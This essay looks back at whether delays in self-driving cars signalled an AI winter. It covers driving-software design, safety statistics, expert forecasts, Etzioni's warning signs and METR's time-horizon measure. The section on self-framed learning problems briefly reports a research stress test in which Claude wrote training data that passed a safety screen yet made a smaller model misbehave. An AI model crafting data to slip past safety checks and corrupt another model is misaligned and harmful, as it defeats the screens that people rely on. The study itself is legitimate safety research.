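A reader, Richard Hershberger, objected that the hype had come from the companies themselves, and that the people now telling him he should never have believed it were often the same ones who had called him a Luddite for doubting it. Templeton replied that he had seen very little hype from the top companies apart from Tesla. He thought the public had heard that Waymo would have a service in 2018 and assumed this meant rides in their own town in 2019. Templeton was largely right about Waymo, but Hershberger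 had the stronger case overall, since GM, Ford and Lyft had all set target years and missed them. Templeton's account of the technology has held up well. Waymo started on easy streets and spread from there, though it took several years longer than the enthusiasts hoped.

Ann Miura-Ko, an investor on Lyft's board, told Brandom that people who expected cars to go straight from no automation to Level 5 would see every partial improvement as a failure.

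Ng's newsletter took a different view in the autumn of 2019. It acknowledged that the cars were in trouble and ran an item called *Driverless Cars Stall*. But *AI Winter Sets In*, part of a Halloween series on things to fear, found little sign of one. AI was earning significant revenue, so companies had a reason to keep investing, and research depended less than ever on governments, whose cuts had helped bring on the earlier winters. The newsletter still took seriously the danger that failures in driving "could become indictments of the entire field".

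Piekniewski had answered this in advance when he wrote that expected returns matter more than present ones. He was right about bubbles in general, because a profitable industry can still crash if investors have paid too much for it. But to predict a crash in AI, he needed to show that investment in it depended mainly on self-driving cars, and he gave no figures for this.

### Funding and research after 2018

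Venture capital funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70 percent more than the year before, according to figures in *AI Winter Sets In*. In February 2019 alone, companies working on self-driving cars raised more than $1.6 billion, according to The Robot Report. That was eleven months after the death in Tempe, so the prediction that each fatality would halve the number of willing investors had failed its first test. The sum is about twice what all AI start-ups raised in an average month of 2018, which suggests that Piekniewski was right about how much investors were staking on cars, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of investment.

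Many researchers were in a sober mood by the end of 2019. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* quotes a Wired report from that December's NeurIPS, the field's main conference. The report mentioned fading hopes for robotaxis alongside doubts about deep learning in general. Facebook's head of AI said the field could not keep progressing just by building bigger systems. "At some point we're going to hit the wall," he said, adding that in many ways it already had.

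The following year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the image network of 2012. It was a large advance, mostly because of its size. In 2018 Piekniewski had asked whether a network a thousand times bigger than the 2012 one would give qualitatively better results, and had answered "Apparently not". GPT-3 worked on text, so it doesn't settle whether he was right about images, but his forecast was about deep learning as a whole.

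No AI winter came in 2019, 2020 or 2021. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a later forecast, defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI, and it counts only two, which ended in 1980 and 1993. At the start of 2021, Wikipedia's *AI winter* article listed the same two major winters. Neither source directly measures investment in those years, but observers are very unlikely to have missed a fall that large.

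Piekniewski had compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to time, so a few good years don't strictly refute him. He had also called hype a lagging indicator, so he could treat continued enthusiasm as compatible with his view. These claims make his forecast hard to judge, but he had expected the winter "perhaps sooner rather than later" and thought trouble with self-driving cars would bring it on.

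The self-driving industry did have its own winter. In October, Fortune's *A long cold winter is here for self driving cars* (2022) asked whether any big technology company or carmaker would now give up, and by the end of the year Ford and Volkswagen had stopped funding Argo. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built with deep learning.

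## Was driving a fair test of deep learning?

When a company missed its launch date in 2018 or 2019, the public learned that a whole product was not ready. Besides neural networks, that product included detailed maps and a great deal of hand-written code, and the company had to convince itself and regulators that the car was safe. The delay was evidence against deep learning only if deep learning caused it.

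### Inside a self-driving car of 2018

*Self-Driving Cars*, a 2019 survey of the field by Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, divides the software into a perception system, which works out where the car is and what is around it, and a decision-making system, which chooses what to do. Each system consists of smaller parts, which engineers built in different ways. The table follows the information from the sensors to the wheels.

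| Part | What it does | How engineers built it around 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Record the surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar | Hardware |
| Map | Stores the layout of the road in advance | Mostly surveying and human work, with some neural networks |
| Perception | Finds and labels cars, cyclists, pedestrians and signals | Mostly learned |
| Prediction | Estimates where everyone else will go next | Partly learned, partly written by hand |
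| Planning | Chooses the car's path and speed | Mostly written by hand |
| Control | Turns the path into steering, throttle and braking | Written by hand |

Waymo (2017) explained in a safety report that its team built a detailed three-dimensional map of a place before the cars drove there.

Deep learning had helped most with perception. Around 2012 and 2013, Google's car engineers worked with its AI researchers to apply the new networks to spotting pedestrians. Within months the error rate fell about a hundredfold, according to Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018).

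Predicting how people would move was harder. Waymo's software assumed that pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but can change direction more abruptly (Los Angeles Times, 2017), though real people don't always fit that pattern. Gill Pratt called prediction "by far" the most problematic part of the system in an interview with Ross around 2020 (*The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*).

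Planning relied much less on learning. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, explain how the test cars of the Chinese company Baidu chose a path. For each lane the car could use, the planner lays out rows of points on the road ahead, covering at least eight seconds or 200 metres, and joins them into many possible paths. It then gives each path a cost:

total cost = smoothness cost + obstacle cost + guidance cost

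Baidu's planner penalizes a path more the more sharply it bends and the farther it strays from the middle of the lane. The penalty for getting close to obstacles is zero as long as the car keeps a set distance from everything, rises as the gap narrows, and becomes very large when a collision is likely. The planner picks the path with the lowest total penalty, smooths it, works out a speed along it in a similar way, and finally compares the lanes. Traffic laws are hard limits, so the planner can't break one to get a smoother ride. People chose all the penalties and how much each one counts. By May 2018 Baidu had tested the planner over 42,253 miles of city driving.

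Waymo used more deep learning than this. Its technology chief, Dmitri Dolgov, said in March 2019 that there was "hardly any part of our system where we don't use deep learning", according to Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019). But engineers can use a network for one estimate inside a planner and still write most of the planner themselves. Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, called the company's software a "hybrid system" in an early 2019 lecture at MIT, *Drago Anguelov (Waymo)*. Networks worked well where Waymo had plenty of examples, and for rare situations its engineers added simpler parts based on expert knowledge.

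The hybrid design makes the missed dates harder to interpret. Some of the late software contained little deep learning, so its delay was not a direct failure of deep learning. But engineers wrote those parts by hand partly because the networks of the day could not learn the job from a few examples, which is a limit of deep learning.

### Learning to steer, learning to plan

Nvidia, whose chips run many neural networks, tried to replace the separate parts with a single network. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained this network to turn the image from one camera directly into a steering command, an approach engineers call end-to-end learning.

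Bojarski and colleagues recorded about 72 hours of human driving, much of it in New Jersey, and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in one lane. They then trained the network to match the driver's steering for each image. Competent drivers rarely drift off course, so the recordings held few examples of how to recover from a mistake. The researchers therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, plus others shifted and rotated by software. They paired each added image with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

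The network had only 250,000 weights, but it learned to detect the edges of roads without anyone labelling them. On a typical drive in New Jersey it steered about 98 percent of the time, and it covered ten miles of a divided highway without help. But the 98 percent excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the network controlled only the steering. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, 98 percent means one takeover every five minutes. Pratt later told Ross that companies including Nvidia had tried the end-to-end approach and that it generally had not worked very well.

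Waymo tried training a network to do a smaller part of the job. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that only planned the car's path, leaving perception and control to separate systems. The network received a simplified overhead view of an area 80 metres square, showing the lanes, traffic lights, speed limit and route, with a box for every other road user. From this it had to draw the car's path for the next two seconds. The training data amounted to about 60 days of non-stop driving, twenty times as much as Nvidia had used.

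Copying good drivers was still not enough. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network given the car's recent motion can learn to stop whenever the car is already slowing. When the network is driving, nothing else slows the car, so it never stops. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid the recent motion in half of the training examples. They also bent some of the recorded paths so that the car had to get back on course, and added penalties for hitting things or leaving the road.

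These changes helped a lot in simulation. In 20 approaches to a parked car, the plain imitator hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it, while the final version hit it 10 percent of the time. When runs began with the car off course, the plain imitator never recovered and the final version always did. Waymo then let the network drive a real car at Castle, a former air base, on a road that was not in its training data.

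But it couldn't make U-turns, and its view extended only 64 metres ahead, which is too short for turning off a fast road. Bansal and colleagues judged it "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches", the family of methods that includes Baidu's planner. They published this in December 2018, the month Waymo opened its taxi service near Phoenix. That service, which disappointed so many people, very probably used a planner that a neural network could not yet replace.

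### How much of the driving is learned now

Waymo (2021) reported that every major part of its software, including planning, used machine learning. By the end of 2025 the company had reorganised the system around one large network, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the Waymo Foundation Model. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the model's three main components: one that merges the sensor data, a vision-language model that interprets the scene, and one that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo uses both fast- and slow-thinking models to predict what other road users will do.

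Waymo does not rely on the network alone. Gravell notes in *Waymo AI*, his personal summary of the company's post, that a separate safety check examines the output, and he presumes this check is not learned. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, August 2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. He was talking about his competitors' approach, so he had an interest in stressing its dangers.

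The best evidence that deep learning suits driving comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as they use more computing power to train it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested whether the same holds for driving. They trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 310 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. Each network received five seconds of a scene and had to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once.

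The prediction error fell roughly as a power law of computing power, so each tenfold increase cut it by about the same proportion. The best network size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the computing power. With ten times the computing power, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a driving network needs a lot of data to cover enough of the less common ways people drive.

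Waymo then let the networks drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the network caused a collision, or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell steadily as computing power grew. In 2018 Piekniewski had doubted that much bigger networks would be much better. Waymo found that performance kept improving as networks grew, even in driving, the application he had thought least likely to work.

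The study has limits. Its networks received a list of objects from the perception system rather than raw camera images, and its computing budgets varied by only a little over a hundredfold. The curve also bends at the upper end, as if the error were approaching a floor. This may be because some of what people do in traffic is unpredictable, or because the networks trained on the same examples repeatedly.

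### What else a launch needed

To put a taxi on the road, a company needed more than better networks. It had to show that the car was safe, which can take far more driving than a test fleet can do. It had to run the cars and pay the staff cheaply enough to make money from fares. It also needed permits, which regulators can take back. California took back Waymo's permission to drive on freeways in November 2026, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. With nobody at the wheel, the company could also expect to be blamed for a crash. Pratt feared that people would forgive such a crash less easily because they could not imagine themselves in the driver's place.

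### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone before we could be 95 percent confident that their death rate was lower than human drivers'.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of a death in any single mile, F, was therefore 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through one mile without a death was R = 1 − F. If each mile is independent, the chance of getting through n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

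Now suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. The cars may be safe, or they may have been lucky. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have this much luck with probability Rⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that luck is not the explanation, we need enough miles to push Rⁿ down to 5 percent. Writing C for the confidence:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Rearranging gives Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

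n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −2.996. Because R is so close to 1, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, or −0.0000000109. Dividing the numerator by ln(R) gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. By the same formula, cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have had a 98.6 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so a clean record was almost no evidence of the fleet's death rate. California still required a trained driver behind the wheel of every autonomous car tested on public roads.

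The figure of 275 million miles is also the best case, since it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of just showing that it is below the human one, takes about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure fewer people.

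Regulators didn't insist on this standard for deaths. If they had, a company with a perfect car and a hundred test vehicles in 2016 could not have launched before about 2028. Waymo opened its service after about ten million miles on public roads, and Anguelov says it also staged difficult situations on closed tracks and simulated the equivalent of 25,000 cars. The RAND calculation therefore helps explain why a careful company would go slowly, but it doesn't explain the whole delay.

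The safety engineer Peter Ladkin defended the mathematics in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025, writing that he saw nothing dated about the calculation and that a Bayesian version would come out much the same. But the mileage has changed a great deal since 2016. Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million each quarter, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million by now.

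Passing that number proves nothing about deaths unless the miles were free of fatal crashes. The human benchmark also covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. And Waymo keeps changing its software, so the early miles are weak evidence about the current version.

The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

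### How much a missed date proves

In 2018, a reader who saw companies miss their dates had to ask how likely this would have been if deep learning were doing fine. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that deep learning is stalling. Suppose also that, if it is, the companies have a 95 percent chance of missing their dates. Let q be the chance that they miss them even if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a stall once the dates have passed:

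P(stall, given missed dates) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × q)

Deep learning stalls in 200 of 1,000 imaginary worlds, and the companies miss their dates in 190 of those. If missed dates are 80 percent likely even when deep learning isn't stalling, the companies are also late in 640 of the other 800 worlds. Deep learning is therefore stalling in 190 of the 830 worlds where the companies are late. That is about 23 percent, up from 20 percent before the missed dates, so the reader has barely any reason to change her mind.

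If missed dates are only 20 percent likely without a stall, the companies are late in 160 of the 800 healthy worlds. Deep learning is then stalling in 190 of the 350 worlds with late cars, or about 54 percent, and she should take the delay very seriously. Two people who agree on everything about neural networks could still reach 23 and 54 percent because they disagree about how often ambitious engineering projects run late.

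The true figure was probably closer to 80 percent than to 20. Executives had good reasons to name early years, and proving safety was slow even for a good car. The last part of the job also took much longer than the first. Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at Waymo, told an MIT class that the first 90 percent of the technology took only 10 percent of the time and the last 10 percent was taking ten times the initial effort, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*. Anyone who set a date by extrapolating from an impressive early demonstration would have missed it, even if deep learning improved steadily.

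The eighteen missed dates on Brooks's list had common causes, because the companies were working on the same problem, reading the same optimistic press and watching one another's announcements. Together they are therefore little stronger as evidence of a stall than a few misses would be. If the reader treated them as independent, they would raise her estimate of a stall from 20 percent to about 85 percent, even with q at 80 percent.

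### What the road exposed

Knowing why self-driving cars were late was more useful for judging deep learning than knowing only that they were late. Part of the reason was a real weakness in neural networks that the engineer Mary Cummings calls brittleness, meaning that an algorithm fails when conditions move outside a narrow set of assumptions. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives examples from the road. A network that recognises motorcycles may not recognise one lying on its side after a crash. Snow over part of a lane marking or a branch in front of a sign can also confuse a network. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision algorithm took it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign.

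Cummings's explanation is that people reason both from the bottom up and from the top down, while machine learning works only from the bottom up. A driver in snow sees bits of a painted line, which is bottom-up reasoning, and uses experience to infer where the rest must be, which is top-down. Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping in a lane involves the least, followed by stopping at a stop sign, recognising one behind leaves, and making sense of several signs that contradict each other. Machine learning was good at the easier tasks, and companies gave most of their demonstrations in easy conditions, on sunny days and well-marked roads. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it, but Cummings doubts that they can do this for every new sensor and condition.

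One of Cummings's cases is weaker than it looks. A truck driver backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up too, and the two vehicles collided. Cummings blames the shuttle's inability to understand what the driver intended. But she also mentions that the shuttle could not drive in reverse, so it could not have backed out of the way even if it had understood.

Pratt made a similar argument about prediction. If he sees a mother holding a child's hand at a red light, he is fairly sure they won't walk into the road, but he is much less sure about two teenagers with skateboards. He bases this on knowing what it is like to be a teenager or a parent, not on studying 100,000 cases of each. Burgard, who was building these systems, said that people had tried giving the software rules for such cases, but that the rules were very hard to tune and sometimes contradicted each other.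 Learning from data worked better, but it needed far more data than anyone had expected. He also told Ross that progress was no longer as steep as it had been a few years earlier.

The standard tests had mostly hidden this weakness. An image benchmark typically scores a network on photographs much like the ones it trained on, and reports the average. Failing on one strange picture in ten thousand barely lowers the score, but on the road, what the network fails to recognize may be a person. Anguelov's lecture included unusual scenes such as a cyclist carrying a stop sign, which a car should not obey, and a group of people dressed as dinosaurs.

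ChauffeurNet also showed that a network can score better on recorded driving but drive worse. On 10,000 recorded examples, the plain imitator predicted paths closer to the human driver's than the final version did. In simulation, however, it drove much worse, because each small error put the car in a slightly less familiar position and led to the next error. But Baniodeh and colleagues found that the two kinds of result improved together when the networks grew and the design stayed the same.

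Driving was a fair test of whether the networks of 2018 could be trusted in situations they had not been trained on, and they failed it. But it was a poor measure of how fast deep learning was improving, because a network can get much better every year and still be too unreliable to drive a taxi.

Cummings probably drew too strong a conclusion from the weakness. She wrote that machine learning would be unable to handle even simple negotiation between drivers for the foreseeable future, but within a few years Waymo's cars were carrying passengers through San Francisco. Pratt was more careful, saying that he did not know how to solve the problem but that there "isn't anything that's telling us that it can't be done".

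Her warning that a good demonstration doesn't show that a system is ready has held up better. In his 2019 lecture, Anguelov played a video of a Waymo car correctly navigating traffic cones. Sataua reports that in November 2026 Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide after its cars repeatedly had trouble in construction zones.

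## Did progress in driving track progress in other fields?

Much of the delay in robotaxis had little to do with deep learning, but it could still have been a good guide to AI in 2018 if progress had also slowed in translation, medicine and mathematics. Three kinds of evidence allow a comparison: dates that researchers forecast in 2016, a list of warning signs from 2020, and measurements from 2025 of how fast AI was improving in different fields.

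### What researchers expected in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks and jobs. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Each person answered only some of the questions, so most single-task forecasts come from 30 to 50 people. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do each task.

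| Task | What would count | Expected | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | About as good as a fluent speaker with no training as a translator | 2024 | Met |
| School essays | A history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met |
| Truck driving | A machine could do the job better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Partly met, on some highway routes |
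| Surgery | A machine could do the job better and more cheaply than a person | 2053 | Not met |
| Mathematical research | Routinely and autonomously proving theorems fit for top journals, and choosing the theorems | About 2059 | Largely met |

The researchers were about right on trucks and badly wrong on mathematics.

AI managed the two language tasks first, as expected. Today's chatbots easily meet the standard for translation, which was modest because it covered only popular languages and most types of text. The researchers expected essays to take somewhat longer than they did. ChatGPT was writing passable history essays soon after its release in November 2022, and software that looks for copied passages rarely catches them because ChatGPT composes new sentences.

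Trucks are the hardest case to judge. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, the leading American company, had driven 440,000 miles by June on ten driverless routes across the southern United States. A large freight carrier had agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. In October, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) confirmed that some of the trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver. Aurora had told its shareholders in February that the trucks could run driverless in rain, fog and heavy wind, and that its system had not been to blame for any collision. But 440,000 miles is far too short a distance to judge much about deaths, since Kalra and Paddock's minimum was about 600 times as long.

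Other companies are further behind. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak's highway trucks still carried a safety observer in September and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Many others gave up, including Waymo and Uber, which abandoned their truck programs, and Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which closed.

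Highways are easier than city streets for people, but they pose their own problems for self-driving trucks. Paxton explains that a heavy truck moves fast and needs a long distance to stop, so its software has to notice trouble much earlier. A broken-down truck can also block several lanes. By law, the driver is supposed to get out and set up flares or other warning devices, so Aurora had to find a way to warn traffic with nobody aboard. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, notes that the start-ups present their technology as the answer to trucking's safety problem, with more than five thousand deaths a year, but considers many questions still open.

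The survey asked about the whole job, which includes the inspections, repairs and paperwork that Karen Levy describes. The 2027 forecast will probably be too early for all of that, though it looks about right for highway driving alone. Anyone who had based their expectations on these researchers' forecasts rather than on carmakers' would have had no reason to be disappointed in 2018.

Chris Urmson, the source of the 30-to-50-year figure in Brooks's argument about AGI, is Aurora's chief executive. In July, Aurora (2026) quoted him as saying the company was in a position to put hundreds of driverless trucks on the road in 2026.

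### Mathematics came three decades early

The researchers expected mathematics to be the last of the five tasks, 43 years away. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was resolved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

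The survey's definition is stricter than solving famous problems, because the machine must work on its own and choose what to prove. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) describes a result in number theory from a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. People posed that conjecture, which dates from the 1980s, as well as the other famous problems. Machines have therefore met the requirement to prove theorems more clearly than the requirement to choose them. Even so, hardly anyone reading the survey in 2017 would have expected this much before the 2050s.

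Two smaller forecasts went wrong in the same way. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, but no robot could fold that fast by then. They thought AI would need until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI systems can now settle famous research problems, so they are presumably well past that level.

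Surgeons still do the operating in 2026, so it is too soon to mark the forecast for 2053.

Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) assessed the survey's forecasts for narrow tasks as of March 2023. The surveyed researchers' dates implied that nine milestones should have happened by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. Their forecasts would have been less accurate if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times slower or 1.5 times faster. So they had the overall pace about right.

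The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore gave them a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks could have given each of the survey's 32 milestones a 28 percent chance, which also implies nine successes. Since ten milestones were met, that person would have scored about 0.22. If Levermore's score covers all 32, the researchers' knowledge of the differences between tasks improved their score by about 0.01.

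The people building AI systems could roughly predict how many tasks the systems would master, but hardly which ones. A single task, such as driving, was therefore a poor way to judge the progress of the whole field.

The exact years are less reliable than the order, because small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years. For others, who were asked about every occupation, a logically very similar question, the figure was 122 years.

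### Four canaries

Oren Etzioni, who had sat on Stanford's forecasting panel, treated driving as a different kind of indicator: a possible early warning of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he called such warnings canaries, after the birds miners carried because they collapsed from poisonous gas before people did. He proposed four: machines that frame their own learning problems, self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as a real conversation on a rich topic.

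Etzioni left out the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because he thought a machine that could pass it would already have human-level intelligence. He also left out games. He credited the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the human champions at Go to the engineers who framed the problem and designed the solution, and who needed years of work to extend such a success to the next task.

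He chose driving because it combines difficulties that earlier AI tasks had not. Drivers make life-and-death decisions in real time, and they have to deal with both an unpredictable physical world and other people. He gave the example of a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, an unusual situation in which AI can fail catastrophically. He favoured putting limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count the canary as fallen only when machines drove as well as people.

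Piekniewski had taken the delays in self-driving cars as a sign that deep learning was failing. Etzioni drew a weaker conclusion that is easier to defend, that human-level AI was a long way off. He also meant people to be reassured as long as his "canaries", the warning signs of human-level AI, hadn't appeared, and none had. In an interview that October, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said that without those signs the danger was still hypothetical, and "Decades, maybe even centuries out". He added that full autonomy for cars was further away than people had thought.

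The table gives the state of each sign six years later, in roughly the order in which they began to fall.

| Sign | What would count | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Fallen, by about 2023 |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, beyond limited services | Partly fallen, from about 2024 |
| AI doctors | Matching human doctors across a wide range of work | Partly fallen, in simulated cases |
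| Learning problems | Choosing what to learn, preparing the data, using feedback | Partly fallen; people still usually choose the goal |

AI mastered dialogue first and most completely. In a 2020 interview, Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer. The question tests whether a machine can work out that "it" means the trophy, and any leading chatbot now answers it easily. Etzioni also said that he would begin a proper Turing test by giving the machine the SAT, the American college admission test, including the essay. A good language model could now pass that step too.

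Progress in driving is harder to score. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, which suggests that they have passed the human level where they run. But they run in mapped areas, request help from people, and came off the freeways again in November 2026. Etzioni had excluded limited services in advance, so self-driving cars have made progress toward his criterion but have not met it.

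For doctors, the best evidence comes from *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026). Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they reached a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. This is much closer to a doctor's work than labeling a scan, because the system has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. It still leaves out a good part of Etzioni's description, since a simulated patient can't be frightened or leave things out from embarrassment, and the system didn't have to treat anyone.

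Medicine also resembles driving in how long proof takes. Etzioni wrote in 2020 that AI could already analyze medical images with superhuman accuracy. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomized trial of AI in breast-cancer screening among about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. A radiologist still took part in reading the scans.

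Etzioni considered self-framed learning problems the most interesting of the four. He compared machine learning to feeding baby penguins, whose parents catch the fish, chew it and put it into their mouths. People likewise choose the problem, label the data and define success, and the machine does only the last step. Machines now do more of this themselves. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) describes a stress test in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote training data for a smaller model. The data had to pass a safety screen and still make the smaller model behave badly, and Claude kept trying until it succeeded. The researchers set the goal, but Claude prepared the data and learned from its failures, two steps that Etzioni thought only people could do.

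Progress in driving was a poor guide to progress in dialogue. When Etzioni wrote, Waymo was already driving some passengers around Chandler with nobody at the wheel, while Alexa couldn't work out whether "it" in a sentence meant a trophy or a suitcase. Driving seemed closer to the milestone he had set for it, but dialogue reached its milestone within about three years, and driving still has not.

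A better clue about language was available at the time. In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the forum LessWrong that reprints Etzioni's article, a commenter pointed to the language model GPT-2. It had raised the best machine score on questions like the one about the trophy from 63 to 71 percent, while people scored about 92 percent. *Response to Oren Etzioni* also mentions that GPT-2 had needed little spoon-feeding, since its makers had mostly given it a huge amount of text from the internet.

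The LessWrong critic agreed with much of Etzioni's list of warning signs, and accepted that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would mean human-level AI was near. But Etzioni promised that after one of these signs appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. The critic replied that if the signs mean human-level AI is close, they come too late to start preparing, because preparing might take many years.

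The critic somewhat overstated how near Etzioni had said the end would be, since Etzioni had called his canaries early warnings. But the critic was right on the main point, because how much warning a sign gives is a separate question from how long the preparations take, and Etzioni estimated neither. One of the signs also appeared quickly while the others have been emerging gradually for years, so people can disagree about whether the warning has come.

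### Comparing growth rates

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compares how fast AI has improved at different kinds of tasks, whereas forecasts and warning signs show only which tasks AI learned to do. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of 100 minutes succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 100 minutes, though the model itself may need only five.

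To estimate a horizon, METR compares a model's success on short and long tasks and fits a curve. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how strongly success depends on the task's length. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. On the software tasks for which METR first developed the measure, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 65 percent of 50-minute tasks and 35 percent of 200-minute tasks.

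A drive doesn't come divided into tasks, so METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. Suppose that disengagements come at random, on average once every m minutes. The chance of driving for t minutes without one is then:

P(no disengagement) = e^(−t / m)

The horizon is the value of t that makes this one half, which is m × ln 2, or about 0.693 × m.

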